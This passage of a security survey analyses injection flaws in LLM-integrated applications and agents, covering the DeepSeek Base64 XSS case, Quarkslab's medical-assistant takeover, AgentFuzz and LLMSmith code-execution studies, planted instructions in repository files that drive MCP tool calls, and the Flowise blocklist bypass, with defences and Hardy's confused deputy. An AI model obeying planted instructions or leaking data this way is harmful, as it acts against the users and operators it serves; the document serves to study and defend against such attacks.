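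By Rein's own account, the damage was small. The researchers obtained the prompt material, the tool details and the map keys, but they read no user data outside their own test session and changed nothing on the live systems. They found the flaws on 12 March 2026 and reported them to the retailer the next day. Rein says the retailer had still not fixed them on 16 July. The retailer may have been slow, or it may have judged the findings less serious than Rein did.

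Rein argues more broadly that LLM gateways, which inspect the prompts entering a model and the replies leaving it, can't protect an agent that acts on other systems, because they don't observe the agent's tool calls or the content it retrieves. The argument is sound for a gateway that inspects only prompts and replies. It extends the earlier argument about firewalls, since checking x and the final answer still misses what the sink received in between.

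However, the retailer's assistant illustrates this less well than Rein suggests. Part of the trouble was that the filter covered the search field poorly. A gateway applied equally to both routes would at least have inspected the text, though it might still have let the attack through. Rein also says that the models inside gateways can themselves be manipulated, but that is a separate claim about how well such filters judge text.

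### How far to trust the accounts

Rein's conclusion closely matches the product it sells. Wheatley (2026), in *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents*, describes software that runs alongside an agent and monitors everything from the user's prompts to database access and calls to other services. The company announced the funding on 8 October, less than three months after its report. The findings may still be true, but Rein had a reason to choose a target that suited its argument and to describe the results as alarmingly as possible.

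The other firms have similar interests. Synack sells security testing, and Mohamed's post ends with an advertisement for it. Few companies would publish an article about a failed attempt to break into a chatbot, so these accounts can't be used to estimate how often such attacks succeed. Laboratory success rates don't provide that figure either, because the researchers chose or built the systems they tested.

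Outsiders can rarely check the details. Quarkslab, another security firm, attacked a customer's live system but demonstrated the flaws on an imitation, a fictional medical assistant, to keep the customer confidential. Readers can follow the attack on the imitation but can't confirm that the original behaved the same way. Mohamed's target, the order chatbot in the retelling and Rein's retailer are also anonymous.

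The order chatbot report is still easy to believe, because the mechanism is simple and common, and Tenable found practically the same fault in a product whose maker could have disputed the finding. Mohamed's account is plausible because it includes the failures and wrong guesses along the way, and the other Synack tester saw similar behaviour. Rein's claim to have run code has no comparable support.

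Landerer, Martinez and colleagues examined 20 chatbot plugins, which are ready-made chatbots that a website owner can install. Eight of them, in use on more than 1,500 websites, didn't verify the conversation history, so an attacker could invent earlier messages and have the model treat them as real. Three plugins, on more than 500 sites, exposed the developer's instructions. These numbers don't measure leaks of orders or databases, but they do show that careless connections between websites and models are common.

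### What the model added

Imagining an ordinary web form in place of the model helps separate the flaws the model creates from those it only makes reachable. The order lookup would still leak, because the fault is in the function behind the form. In the work-order service, a form with a parameterised query would have prevented the injection, so the developer introduced the vulnerability by letting a model write the query.

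| System | Flaws that would remain with an ordinary form | What the model added |
|---|---|---|
| Work-order service | Probably a database account with access to far more than work orders | Queries whose structure depended on the user's words, and the correction of an altered name |
| Order chatbot | No login or ownership check, predictable numbers, no limit on lookups | A way to reach the lookup in plain English |
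| Shopping assistant | Map keys readable in the app's traffic | Obedience to instructions in retrieved content, and disclosure of its prompt and tools |

The entry for the work-order service involves some guesswork because Mohamed could see only requests and replies. Old code that joined the user's text to a command could also have caused the early error from a quotation mark, but the model is the more likely cause, given how it placed values and repaired a name. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's view that a model usually creates no new flaw fits the order chatbot. It fits the work-order service only if the flaw is the decision to run whatever SQL the model produces, since the database itself was working as intended.

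Rein's claim about running code is missing from the table because it could belong in either column. If the agent had a tool for running programs and the model used it for an attacker, the model was essential to the attack. If the tool had a bug that let input text run as a command, an ordinary form connected to the same tool might have had the same problem.

In the chatbot Pandya tested, also for Synack, the language model added very little to the danger. The login page accepted any username. After logging in, Pandya asked what the chatbot could do, learned that it could run SQL, and had it run several queries, one of which returned ten rows from a table of people. The chatbot's database account was "postgres", normally the administrator's account, and could also read files on the server. A plain query box with the same login page and account would have been just as dangerous.

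SRLabs, a security research firm, goes further and says that the most severe flaws in AI assistants often have nothing to do with prompt injection or manipulation of the model. In its example, the website code for a large organisation's public assistant contained the address of the backend, which was publicly accessible and running in debug mode.

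## Encoded text that the model decodes and the browser runs

The sink in the previous cases was usually a database. A chatbot on a web page has another sink, the browser of the person reading its replies. If the page inserts a reply as code, anyone who can influence the reply can run a program in that browser.

### Cross-site scripting

A browser receives a web page as HTML, which is text marked up with tags in angle brackets. The tag `<b>` makes the words after it bold, and other tags contain or load scripts, which are small programs that the browser runs. Suppose a shop's search page repeats the visitor's search term above the results. If the visitor types `<b>shoes</b>` and the page inserts it unchanged, the word appears in bold, because the browser cannot distinguish the visitor's tags from the shop's. If the visitor typed a script instead, the browser would run it as if it came from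 the shop.

Security engineers call this cross-site scripting, or XSS. It becomes dangerous when the script runs in somebody else's browser. After a user logs in, most sites give the browser a session token, a string that identifies the user in later requests. A script that copies the token lets the attacker use the account without a password.

In a reflected attack, the script travels in a request, for example through a link the victim clicks, and the site immediately returns it in the page. In a stored attack, the site saves the script, perhaps as a comment, and displays it to later visitors. Either way, the script normally passes through a request first, so a firewall can look for it there. According to OWASP CRS's *What's In The Rules*, one group of rules searches user input for scripts, HTML tags and JavaScript, the language of most web scripts. The rules for outgoing pages look for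 leaked data and signs of a compromised server, but no group of them is for cross-site scripting.

Even for ordinary websites, OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* advises against using firewalls to prevent these attacks. People regularly find new ways past the rules, and some attacks happen entirely inside the browser, where a firewall can't inspect them. A language model between the user and the browser adds another difficulty, because the script may not exist until the model writes it.

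### The DeepSeek case

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, found such a flaw in late 2024, about two weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1-Lite. Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI* recounts that he sent the chatbot a plain-English request, containing no script, for a list of well-known test strings for cross-site scripting. The model wrote the list, the chat page treated the list as live content, and one of the strings ran.

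So far Rehberger had only attacked Rehberger's own account. To reach another user's, an attacker would need that user to give the chatbot something the attacker had written. DeepSeek accepted documents for analysis, so Rehberger prepared a text file of the kind that a victim might receive from a stranger and upload. This was an indirect prompt injection:

- **What went in:** a file containing an encoded string and an instruction to decode it. The encoding was Base64, which represents data using 64 common characters.
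- **What the model did:** it decoded the string and gave the result, a piece of HTML containing a script, as its reply.
- **What the browser executed:** the script, which read the user's session token and displayed it on the screen.

Anyone with the token could take over the session. The demonstration didn't send the token anywhere, but Rehberger notes that this step would have been easy to add.

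Rehberger encoded the script because an obvious one usually triggers firewalls and makes many models and applications refuse the request. But the account doesn't show that DeepSeek had a firewall, or that the same file with a readable script would have failed. The case is strong evidence that a model can turn encoded text into a working script, but only indirect evidence about firewalls. McHugh and colleagues cite it as an example of conventional filters failing, but they report no measurements of their own.

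Rehberger found no address for reporting security problems, so he used the app's "Contact Us" feature. DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day later, after a few messages. It's unclear from the account what the company changed. Changing how the page displayed replies would have dealt with the cause. If the company had only told the model not to write scripts, the page would have remained vulnerable to any reply that contained one.

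Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian classify the case as reflected cross-site scripting because the script appeared immediately in the model's reply. If the application had saved the reply in a report or support ticket and shown it to someone else in the same unsafe way, the attack would have been stored cross-site scripting.

A later report about DeepSeek is more doubtful. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-26210* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, describes scripts running on a separate DeepSeek domain, and notes that third parties object that this is intended. The domain's name suggests that it exists to run web pages the model has written. If so, the objection is reasonable, because browsers keep each domain's stored data separate, so a script there couldn't read the chat site's token.

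### Why decoding before matching is not enough

A firewall could have decoded Base64 too. AWS's firewall has optional decoders for Base64, hexadecimal text, web addresses, HTML, JavaScript and a few other formats, but each one a customer turns on uses more of the firewall's processing allowance. A decoder also works on the whole part of the request that the rule selects, and in a chat message that part may be mostly English with an encoded string in the middle.

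Firewalls have another way to deal with encodings they can't read, which is to refuse them. One CRS rule for web forms permits four character encodings, the schemes by which computers store letters as numbers, and blocks all others. Nobody has to list the dangerous ones. Even this rule had a bug for years that let forbidden encodings through in some requests, as OWASP CRS's *CVE-2026-21876* (2026) disclosed when its developers fixed it in January 2026. (They had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.)

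The same approach doesn't work for a chatbot, because a Base64 string consists of ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols, all of them valid in any permitted character encoding. A rule that blocked every long string without spaces would also block web addresses, serial numbers and much of what a programmer might paste into a chat.

A model can decode text without anyone selecting a decoder. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) reports a test in which three current models decoded nearly every Base64 and hexadecimal message they received. Both formats are on AWS's list, so a well-configured firewall could in principle have decoded them too. Firewalls have more difficulty with changes to text that no list contains, such as the misspelled catalogue name that the work-order service's model corrected before using it in a query.

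A check placed after the model avoids much of this difficulty, because the script must by then be in a form the browser can run. The check is also easier here than with SQL. A filter can't block all SQL, but a chatbot's reply hardly ever needs to run a script, so the application can make all scripts in replies harmless without deciding which are malicious.

### A medical assistant and an administrator's account

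Quarkslab found a more serious version of the flaw in its customer's live system and used the imitation medical assistant to describe it in June 2026. The testers started with an ordinary account and took control of an administrator's. They used an automated tool to send many prompts, which the application didn't limit, and checked the replies for anything unusual.

Four weaknesses combined to make the takeover possible:

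| Weakness | What it contributed | The usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| The page displayed the model's replies as live content | A script in a reply ran in the browser | Encode or sanitise the reply |
| The site had no adequate content security policy | The browser had no instruction to block the script | Send a strict policy |
| Scripts could read the session cookie | The script could copy the user's session token | Mark the cookie as unreadable by scripts |
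| The backend didn't check who owned a conversation | Another user could open the attacker's conversation | Check ownership on the server |

At first the script ran only in the testers' own conversation, which gave them nothing they didn't already have. It became dangerous to others because the application didn't check who owned a conversation. Each conversation had a predictable web address, and any logged-in user who opened that address received its contents, even though the interface had no button for sharing. When an administrator opened the testers' conversation, the script in the stored reply ran in the administrator's browser and exposed the administrator's session.

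The order chatbot in the earlier field report had the same kind of missing ownership check, which directly exposed customers' details. In this case, the missing check also allowed the attack to reach the administrator. A firewall inspecting the administrator's request would have found only the address of a conversation, and letting it through would have been correct.

Unlike in the DeepSeek case, the model here decoded nothing and only included the testers' text in its reply. A firewall might have recognised that text on the way in, though Quarkslab doesn't mention one. A comment box that saved users' text and displayed it as carelessly would have had the same flaw. The original model is no longer available and Quarkslab used a custom one to reproduce its behaviour, so one detail is hard to check even on the imitation.

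The testers also found a leak that needed no script. The page displayed images from outside servers, and a browser fetches an image by sending a request to its address. The model could be made to put a summary of a patient's medical data into an image address, so the owner of the outside server would receive the data when the browser requested the image.

### Encoding the output

Quarkslab mainly recommended treating every reply from the model as untrusted, and validating and encoding it before display. Output encoding replaces characters that have a special meaning with codes that the browser shows as plain characters. In HTML, `<` becomes `&lt;`. The visitor who searched for `<b>shoes</b>` would see exactly those characters on the page, and a script would appear as harmless text. Like a parameterised query, encoding doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so it works whether the script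 came from a user, a document or a model.

The right encoding depends on where the text goes. OWASP distinguishes ordinary page text, tag attributes, scripts, style rules and web addresses because browsers interpret each of them differently. A reply encoded for one place may still be dangerous in another. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University adds that some places, such as the body of a script, can't safely hold untrusted text at all.

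This is also why encoding has to happen when the page displays the text. OWASP warns against encoding in a component that processes incoming requests, since that component usually can't determine where the text will appear. When a model sits between the request and the page, that component also can't encode the model's reply, because the reply doesn't exist yet.

Modern tools for building web pages encode text automatically, but they also have functions that turn this off. Chatbot developers have a reason to use these functions, because models format their replies with headings, tables and bold type. If a page converts that formatting to HTML and then encodes everything, it will show the tags instead of the formatting.

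### Sanitising what must stay formatted

A sanitiser removes the parts of the HTML that could run code and returns the rest, so the page can keep its formatting. OWASP recommends the DOMPurify library and warns that changing the text after sanitising it can easily undo the protection. The library also needs regular updates because researchers keep finding ways around it.

Home-made sanitisers can fail in the same way as firewalls. DeepChat, an open-source AI chat application, tried to fix an earlier flaw by using a pattern to strip dangerous attributes from diagrams. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66481* (2025) reports that attackers could bypass the pattern with encoded text and then use a script to run programs on the user's computer, because the application gave its pages access to functions outside the browser window. A week later, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67744* (2025) described further faults in the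 same diagram component, which version 0.5.3 fixed.

A sanitiser also keeps whatever its settings allow. One that removes scripts but permits images from any server wouldn't have stopped the leak of medical data through image addresses. The developer could allow images only from the site's own servers or block all images in the model's output.

### Content security policy

A content security policy is a set of rules that a website sends with a page for the browser to enforce. It can restrict which scripts run and where images and other content come from. In *Mitigate cross-site scripting (XSS) with a strict Content Security Policy (CSP)*, Weichselbaum recommends approving individual scripts. The server creates a new random number, called a nonce, for each page and attaches it to the site's own scripts. The browser refuses to run scripts without this number, which an attacker can't guess.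 For pages that don't change, the site can instead list a mathematical fingerprint of each approved script.

A strict policy of this kind applies to everything on the page, whoever wrote it, and should have blocked the scripts in both the DeepSeek and Quarkslab cases. A site can choose a policy loose enough to let them through. McHugh and colleagues write that such policies fail in cases like DeepSeek's because they treat AI-generated content as trusted, but that is wrong as a general statement.

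Most sites with a policy seem to do so. The *Security* chapter of HTTP Archive's 2025 web survey found a policy on 21.9% of sites. Of the policies that restrict scripts, 92% contained "unsafe-inline", a setting that normally allows any script written directly into the page, and only about 20% used nonces. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* found the setting in 46.8% of policies in June 2026, but it also counted policies with no rules about scripts. Report URI, which sells a service for monitoring these policies, gives a plausible explanation for the weak ones. Removing the setting can break a site whose owner doesn't know every script it uses.

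Weichselbaum lists cases in which an attacker can get around even a strict policy by inserting text into an approved script or influencing the address from which an approved script loads another one. A policy that covers only scripts also doesn't stop a false message or a misleading link in a reply. OWASP therefore treats these policies as an extra layer of defence behind encoding and sanitising.

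Marking a session cookie as unreadable by scripts also helps, but it only limits the damage. A script that can't copy the cookie can still act on the site while the victim has the page open. The marking wouldn't have protected DeepSeek's users, because their tokens were in the browser's local storage, which has no such setting.

None of these measures would have fixed the ownership check in the medical application. Even with every script blocked, a logged-in user could still have read other people's conversations.

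## Requests turned into program code and system commands

A browser blocks a script from most of the visitor's computer, but some applications also run model-written code on their own servers, where the code may be able to read files, contact other machines and start other programs. Security engineers call it remote code execution when an outsider can make a server run code the outsider chooses.

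### Why applications run code that a model wrote

Language models are unreliable at long calculations but good at writing short programs to do them. *Generative AI Models* (2024) describes a website that takes a maths problem in words, has a model write code to solve it, and runs the code. An attacker who got the model to write malicious code instead could encrypt a connected database or copy its contents.

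Data analysis works in much the same way. A user uploads a table as a CSV file, a plain-text format for spreadsheets, and asks how many items it contains. PandasAI, a library for such questions, places the question in a longer prompt that describes the table and asks for Python code. It then passes the resulting code to an interpreter, a program that executes it. Python has built-in functions that run any text as code, so a developer can add this step in a single line.

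Templates are a less obvious way for a model's reply to run as code. A template is a page or message with gaps for a program to fill in, and many template engines also evaluate small expressions in those gaps. If an application passes the model's reply to the engine as the template itself, any expression in the reply runs on the server.

In all three cases the sink is an interpreter that executes M(x), the model's output. This is usually more dangerous than executing SQL, because a general programming language can do anything the application's account can do. Parameterised queries don't help, because the user has asked for a new program.

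### Tracing the path from prompt to interpreter

In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Tong Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) examined 11 frameworks, which are libraries for building applications around a model. Their tool, LLMSmith, reads a framework's source code without running it. It starts at the functions that execute code and traces back through their callers until it reaches a function that an application developer would use. It found 51 such paths, 44 of which could lead to arbitrary code execution.

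The researchers checked the paths by hand and found 20 vulnerabilities in ten of the frameworks. Nineteen allowed remote code execution and one let an attacker read and write files. A prompt alone could trigger 17 of them. In 11 of those, the framework ran whatever code the model returned without checking it. In the other six, the framework restricted the code, but the restriction either didn't work properly or could be bypassed.

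A flaw in a framework matters only if an application exposes it, so the researchers also collected 51 public applications that seemed likely to use the vulnerable functions. Some chatbots made up convincing output for programs they had never run, so the researchers first asked for results that a model can't guess, such as the digital fingerprint of a random string. Only 20 applications passed. The researchers then checked whether the server would connect to their own machine, evidence of a kind that Rein's account of the shopping assistant lacks.

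They ran code on 16 applications and carried out SQL injection on one more. They could take full control of the server in 14 of the 16, and get administrator rights in four of those. A plain request was enough for seven of the 16. Another seven needed a prompt that overcame the model's instructions or safety training, and two needed code written to get around restrictions on the server.

These figures don't show how common the flaw is, because the researchers chose applications that were likely to have it. Thirteen of the 51 were broken. But 16 is a large share of the 20 applications that showed they could run code. The attacks worked on 14 of the 24 applications with public source code and 3 of the 27 without. Tong Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to the advantage of being able to read the code. Part of the gap is probably because nine of the applications without public code couldn't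 run programs, compared with one of those with it.

The paper describes the attacks as purely natural language, but most of its sample prompts contain Python. A signature-based filter could therefore often have matched the code, although the researchers didn't test one. An attacker could still have reworded a blocked request.

### Searching agents automatically

Fengyu Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, tested 20 popular open-source agents by fuzzing, which means sending a program many varied inputs and watching what happens. Ordinary fuzzing tools alter characters more or less at random, which is little use when the input has to be a sensible request. The researchers' tool, AgentFuzz, instead works in three stages:

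1. It finds the sinks in an agent's code and the functions that lead to them. A language model reads the names of these functions and writes requests that should make the agent use them.
2. It sends the requests, measures how close each one came to the sink and how well its meaning fits the tool, and keeps the most promising.
3. It rewords these requests until one reaches the sink, then inserts a harmless test value and checks whether the value arrives there.

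AgentFuzz examined 828 places where the agents called a sink and found 34 vulnerabilities in 14 of the agents. The researchers confirmed by hand that all 34 were exploitable. Finding each one took about two hours on average, and the model fees were at most about seven dollars per agent, so an attacker could afford the same search.

| Type of flaw | What the attacker controls | Found | Needed prompt injection |
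|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | Program code run by the interpreter | 13 | 9 |
| Command injection | A command run by the operating system | 5 | 3 |
| Template injection | An expression evaluated by a template engine | 2 | 2 |
| Server-side request forgery | An address that the server fetches | 10 | 0 |
| SQL injection | A database query | 4 | 0 |

Fourteen of the 34 attacks needed prompt injection, and all 14 were meant to run code or commands. Models probably treat a request to run a system command as more suspicious than a request to fetch a web address.

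The agents' developers tended to rely on the model to refuse suspicious requests. The prompt for Microsoft's TaskWeaver agent, for example, included an instruction to reject requests that posed a security risk. Fengyu Liu and colleagues still ran code on it by combining prompt injection with code that bypassed its sandbox. Pedro and colleagues found the same failure when they put access rules in a prompt.

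To find out what AgentFuzz had missed, the researchers reviewed 83 of the places it had not flagged. In 78, users could not control what reached the sink, and strict checks protected another four. The last was vulnerable, but AgentFuzz missed it because the tool looks only for flaws that a single prompt can trigger. The vulnerable code stored the attacker's text during one message and ran it during a later one. A later tool, *ChainFuzzer* (2026), looks for flaws that involve several tools in sequence.

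On the same 20 agents, LLMSmith found 10 of the vulnerabilities and raised 332 false alarms. The comparison is somewhat unfair because LLMSmith recognises only three functions as sinks, which explains 16 of the flaws it missed. Such flaws clearly affect more than a few products. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collected 116 vulnerabilities in software built around language models or in the tools that support it.

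### A local tool and a file in a repository

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from the AI company Anthropic, is a standard for connecting agents to their tools. A program called an MCP server offers one or more tools for tasks such as reading files or managing a cloud account. The user's application, such as a code editor with an AI assistant, connects to the server through an MCP client. When the model writes a tool call, the client passes it to the server, which carries it out.

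One such server, aws-mcp-server, comes from an independent developer and lets an assistant run the command-line program for Amazon's cloud services. NVD's *CVE-2025-5277* (2025), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, warns that a crafted prompt could make the server run any command on its host computer. The security company Snyk, whose researcher found the flaw, rated its severity at 9.4 out of 10. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-5277* (2025), the flaw affects versions before 1.3.0.

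The server had an ordinary command injection flaw. It built its commands unsafely, so text that should have been part of one command could start a second. Anyone able to send the server a request could have exploited this, but an MCP server often runs on a developer's own machine, where an outside attacker can't connect to it.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian explain how the model gets around this obstacle. The attacker plants an instruction in a file in a code repository, a shared folder for a software project. A developer opens the project and includes the file in the assistant's context. Later the developer asks for something harmless, such as a list of cloud storage folders. The model writes the right tool call but follows the planted instruction and adds the attacker's command. The server then runs both.

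This attack wouldn't normally have passed through a web application firewall, because the hostile text arrived as a file and the tool call never left the developer's machine. A developer can fix the server by starting the intended program directly and passing its arguments as a separate list, which works much like a parameterised query. The operating system then receives no combined line of text that could contain a second command.

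That repair wouldn't stop the model from calling a harmful operation that the tool is meant to support. The server holds the developer's cloud credentials, so a well-formed command could still read or change the developer's cloud data.

Similar flaws have appeared since. GitLab's *CVE-2026-5059* (2026) describes a command injection flaw in software also called aws-mcp-server, though possibly a different project. The software's list of allowed commands failed to block the attacker's command. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported three flaws in Anthropic's MCP server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Attackers could exploit them through text that an assistant reads, such as a project's introductory file. Anthropic had published the server to show developers how to connect Git to a model safely, so the problem wasn't limited to hobby projects.

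### A blocklist behind the model

Flowise is a tool for building applications that use language models by dragging components onto a diagram. Its CSV Agent component answers questions about a table by having a model write Python. Before running the code, Flowise checked it with a validator that SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-70477* describes as a fixed blocklist of regular expressions, the kind of pattern the CRS also uses.

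In August 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) disclosed that an attacker could defeat this check. The steps were short:

- **What went in:** a prompt injection sent to an application that used the CSV Agent.
- **What the model did:** it wrote a harmful Python script that matched none of the forbidden patterns.
- **What the backend executed:** the script, with the permissions of the account that ran Flowise.

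Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) notes that an attacker can exploit the flaw without logging in. The flaw has a severity score of 9.5 out of 10. MITRE's *Flowise* (2026), the full catalogue record, includes a note from CISA that a working demonstration exists, but it mentions no real attacks. According to the record's description, version 3.1.3 fixed the flaw, but its list of affected versions stops before 3.1.2, so 3.1.3 is the safer version for administrators to rely on.

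Unlike a web application firewall, the validator inspected the model's output instead of the user's question, so it checked the text after the model had transformed it. But it still had to recognise harmful code by its appearance, which is difficult because a programmer can write the same operation in many ways, and part of what a program does may be determined only while it runs.

Flowise had fixed an earlier flaw in the same component in version 3.1.0. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-41264* (2026) reproduces the record of that flaw. The flaw had the same result as the newer one, and according to the record, the cause was the lack of a proper sandbox. Wiz, a cloud security company, reports that the earlier flaw was a way around a previous patch. Zero Day Initiative's timeline for the newer flaw begins on 23 April 2026, the day the earlier one became public.

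Version 3.1.3 also fixed a related flaw. INCIBE explains that Flowise never applied its checks to the code that loaded the CSV file. A user with permission to edit an application could hide code there, which even a perfect blocklist would have missed, and any visitor's request would then run it.

Filters on model-written code also failed in other products. Tong Liu and colleagues got past PandasAI's limits on keywords and functions, and they bypassed a fix in LlamaIndex by using another library that LlamaIndex allowed.

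A pattern can still work well if it describes allowed code instead of forbidden code. Bisheng, one of the agents that Fengyu Liu and colleagues tested, let only certain numeric values reach one of its interpreters, and this was effective. (Bisheng had seven vulnerabilities elsewhere, more than any other agent in the study.) Such a strict rule suits an application that needs only numbers, but it would make a CSV agent useless, because a CSV agent has to accept a wide variety of programs.

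### Sandboxing

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which code can run without reaching anything valuable outside. Unlike a blocklist, it doesn't have to recognise an attack. A developer can build one in several ways:

- A container gives the code its own file system and keeps it apart from the server's other programs.
- The operating system can limit which of its functions a program may call and how much memory or processor time it may use.
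- A specialised cloud service can run the code on separate machines.
- The user's own browser can run it, so that the code never reaches the server.

Two of the applications that withstood attacks by Tong Liu and colleagues used the last method. They ran the code in Pyodide, a version of Python for browsers and for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. In these applications, the browser isolated the code from the server. Flowise also used Pyodide, but ran it on its server without a sandbox, and SecureLayer7 says that code there had full access to the operating system.

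Auto-GPT, the one framework in which LLMSmith found no vulnerability, ran model-written code in containers. An earlier flaw had let attackers escape the container by overwriting its configuration file. Fengyu Liu and colleagues later found three vulnerabilities in the same project, two of them in templates. They observed that developers often isolate the tool meant for running code but leave sinks exposed in other components.

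A sandbox also can't protect whatever the developer puts inside it. An attacker who runs code in a container may find the key that the application uses to pay for its model, or the customer data under analysis. Blocking network access makes these harder to steal, but some tools need the network. Running aws-mcp-server in a container would protect the developer's files, but the cloud credentials would have to be in the container too. The developer can reduce the damage by giving those credentials only the permissions the tool needs.

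Starting a separate container to sandbox each request takes time and computing power, and Tong Liu and colleagues doubted that traditional sandboxes were practical for these frameworks. Browser-based Python supports fewer libraries and can be very slow to load the first time. These drawbacks seem modest compared with an outsider taking over the server. If a sandbox is impractical, an application can often avoid running general code. For a calculator, Fengyu Liu and colleagues recommend a library made for evaluating mathematical expressions, which is safer than a function that runs any Python.

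### Code requested at run time

Attackers can also use a hosted model, one that runs on its provider's computers, to avoid storing harmful code in a file. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, demonstrated this in a laboratory with a web page that contained no malicious script. When the page opened, it had a well-known model service write the script, and the browser ran the result, turning the page into a fake login form. The script was worded differently on each visit, so a filter had no fixed file to match, and it came from a domain that many companies trust. The model refused an openly malicious request but accepted a reworded one, and in most cases the code worked.

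Unit 42 also mentions reports of malware and ransomware that query a model while running on an infected computer. Signature filters miss both these programs and the web page because the harmful code doesn't exist yet when the filter inspects the file, although neither attack uses a model that passes requests to someone's backend. Defenders can still look for the instructions to the model and the means of contacting it, which the page or program must carry. Unit 42 recommends monitoring what code does inside the browser, a service that Palo Alto Networks sells, and restricting which model services employees can reach from work.

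## The confused deputy: Hardy's compiler and the TicketOracle experiment

In most of the cases so far, the attacker had no direct access to the target database or server, but the application did, and it used that access on the attacker's behalf. This pattern is older than the web. David C calls it the confused deputy, after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a three-page account of an accident at a company that sold time on a shared computer.

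### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Hardy calls it "a nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier. The company, Tymshare, offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into a form that a computer can run. The accident happened as follows:

1. Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler also recorded statistics about its use in a file there, so the company gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX.
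2. The compiler could produce extra output for debugging, and the user chose the name of the file to receive it.
3. SYSX also contained Tymshare's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found that it covered SYSX, and opened the file.
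5. The debugging output replaced the billing records, which were lost.

Hardy rejects several obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to it. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and somebody would have to keep a list of them up to date. Flowise's list of forbidden code patterns had much the same weakness.

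The code that produced the debugging output was correct when a programmer wrote it and became dangerous only when Tymshare later gave the compiler its extra permission. From then on, the compiler had authority from both its user and Tymshare, but it could not specify to the operating system which authority it was using for a particular file.

Tymshare's engineers first let the compiler choose which authority to use when opening a file. If it tried to open the billing file on the user's authority, the operating system would refuse. But some programs turned out to need more than two kinds of authority, and files weren't the only things that needed protection. The last time Hardy wrote down the rule for when a program could open a file, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

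### Naming a thing and having the right to use it

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. A program can't make up a capability, so it must already have one or receive one from another program or a user.

With capabilities, Tymshare would give the compiler a token for the statistics file and nothing else in SYSX. The user would supply a second token for the debugging output, and the compiler could write that output only with the user's token. A user with no token for the billing file couldn't pass one on, so knowing the file's name wouldn't be enough to make the compiler write to it.

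Hardy had a stake in this conclusion as senior architect at Key Logic, whose operating system, KeyKOS, was built on capabilities. Later work supports the remedy for the compiler, but Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities don't prevent every attack of this kind. Capabilities work when the attacker has to tell the deputy which resource to use, but fail when the deputy already has proper access to the resource and the attacker only influences what it writes there.

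Their example of the second case is SQL injection through a web server. The server needs access to the database to do its job, so withholding the capability isn't an option. Rajani and colleagues show that the system can prevent such attacks by tracking where each value came from, and blocking a write to a protected place if an untrusted party influenced it. This takes more work while the program runs. (CaMeL, a defence from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, combines capabilities with tracking of this kind.)

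A programmer can also reintroduce the flaw in a system that uses capabilities. In Karp's *Confused deputy* (2026), a mailing-list discussion, William Leslie pointed out that a deputy could keep its capabilities in a table and let the client choose one. An application does nearly the same thing when it gives a model several powerful tools and lets the user's words determine which one it calls. Mark Miller replied that a deputy is safe if it identifies resources only by capabilities, but that this restriction is too severe for many normal programs.

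### The compiler's counterpart on a modern website

The roles in Hardy's story have close counterparts on a site with a mediating model:

| Hardy's story | Site with a mediating model |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The application, including its model |
| The user who ran the compiler | The visitor who types a request, or someone who planted text for the model to read |
| Permission to write in SYSX | The application's database account, cloud credentials or position inside the network |
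| The file name that the user supplied | A request in plain words, or an instruction in stored text |
| The operating system, which checked the compiler's permission | The database or internal service, which checks only the application's permission |
| The billing file | Other users' records |

The order chatbot fits this table almost exactly. The customer supplied an order number, as Tymshare's user supplied a file name, and the chatbot processed it using the shop's own access to its database.

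A model makes the problem harder in other respects. Hardy's compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output for different purposes, so a programmer could in principle have attached the right authority to each. A query written by a model doesn't show which part of the prompt led to which words.

The compiler both made the request to open the file and held the permission to open it. In a chatbot, the model typically writes the request, while the program around it holds the password and sends the request on. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend checking every tool call when the agent makes it. They consider the main question to be whose authority the call uses and for what task, which can't be determined from a valid password.

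They also point out that a tool can be both a target and a means of attack. An attacker may want to read an email inbox, but can also send it an email containing instructions. When a model follows those instructions, the sender acts with the authority of the person who asked the model to read the inbox.

### Injection as a change of structure

Before language models, researchers could define injection without mentioning authority. In 2006, Su and Wassermann, in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, gave the first formal definition for web applications. In their account, an application builds a query q by joining pieces of text:

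q = q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ

Each piece is either a constant that the programmer wrote or something the user typed, possibly after filtering. The database then parses q, which means working out its grammatical structure as a tree. By their definition, q is an injection attack if it meets two conditions:

- The query is grammatical, so the database can run it.
- At least one piece of user input doesn't fit exactly into a single part of the tree where the programmer allows input.

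In a search for jobs in London, the word "London" fills one place in the query's parse tree, the text value that the database compares with the location column. An input that ended that value early and added its own condition would spread over several parts of the tree and change the structure the programmer intended. The apostrophe in "Fred's Pizza" normally produces a query that doesn't parse, which is an error but not an attack.

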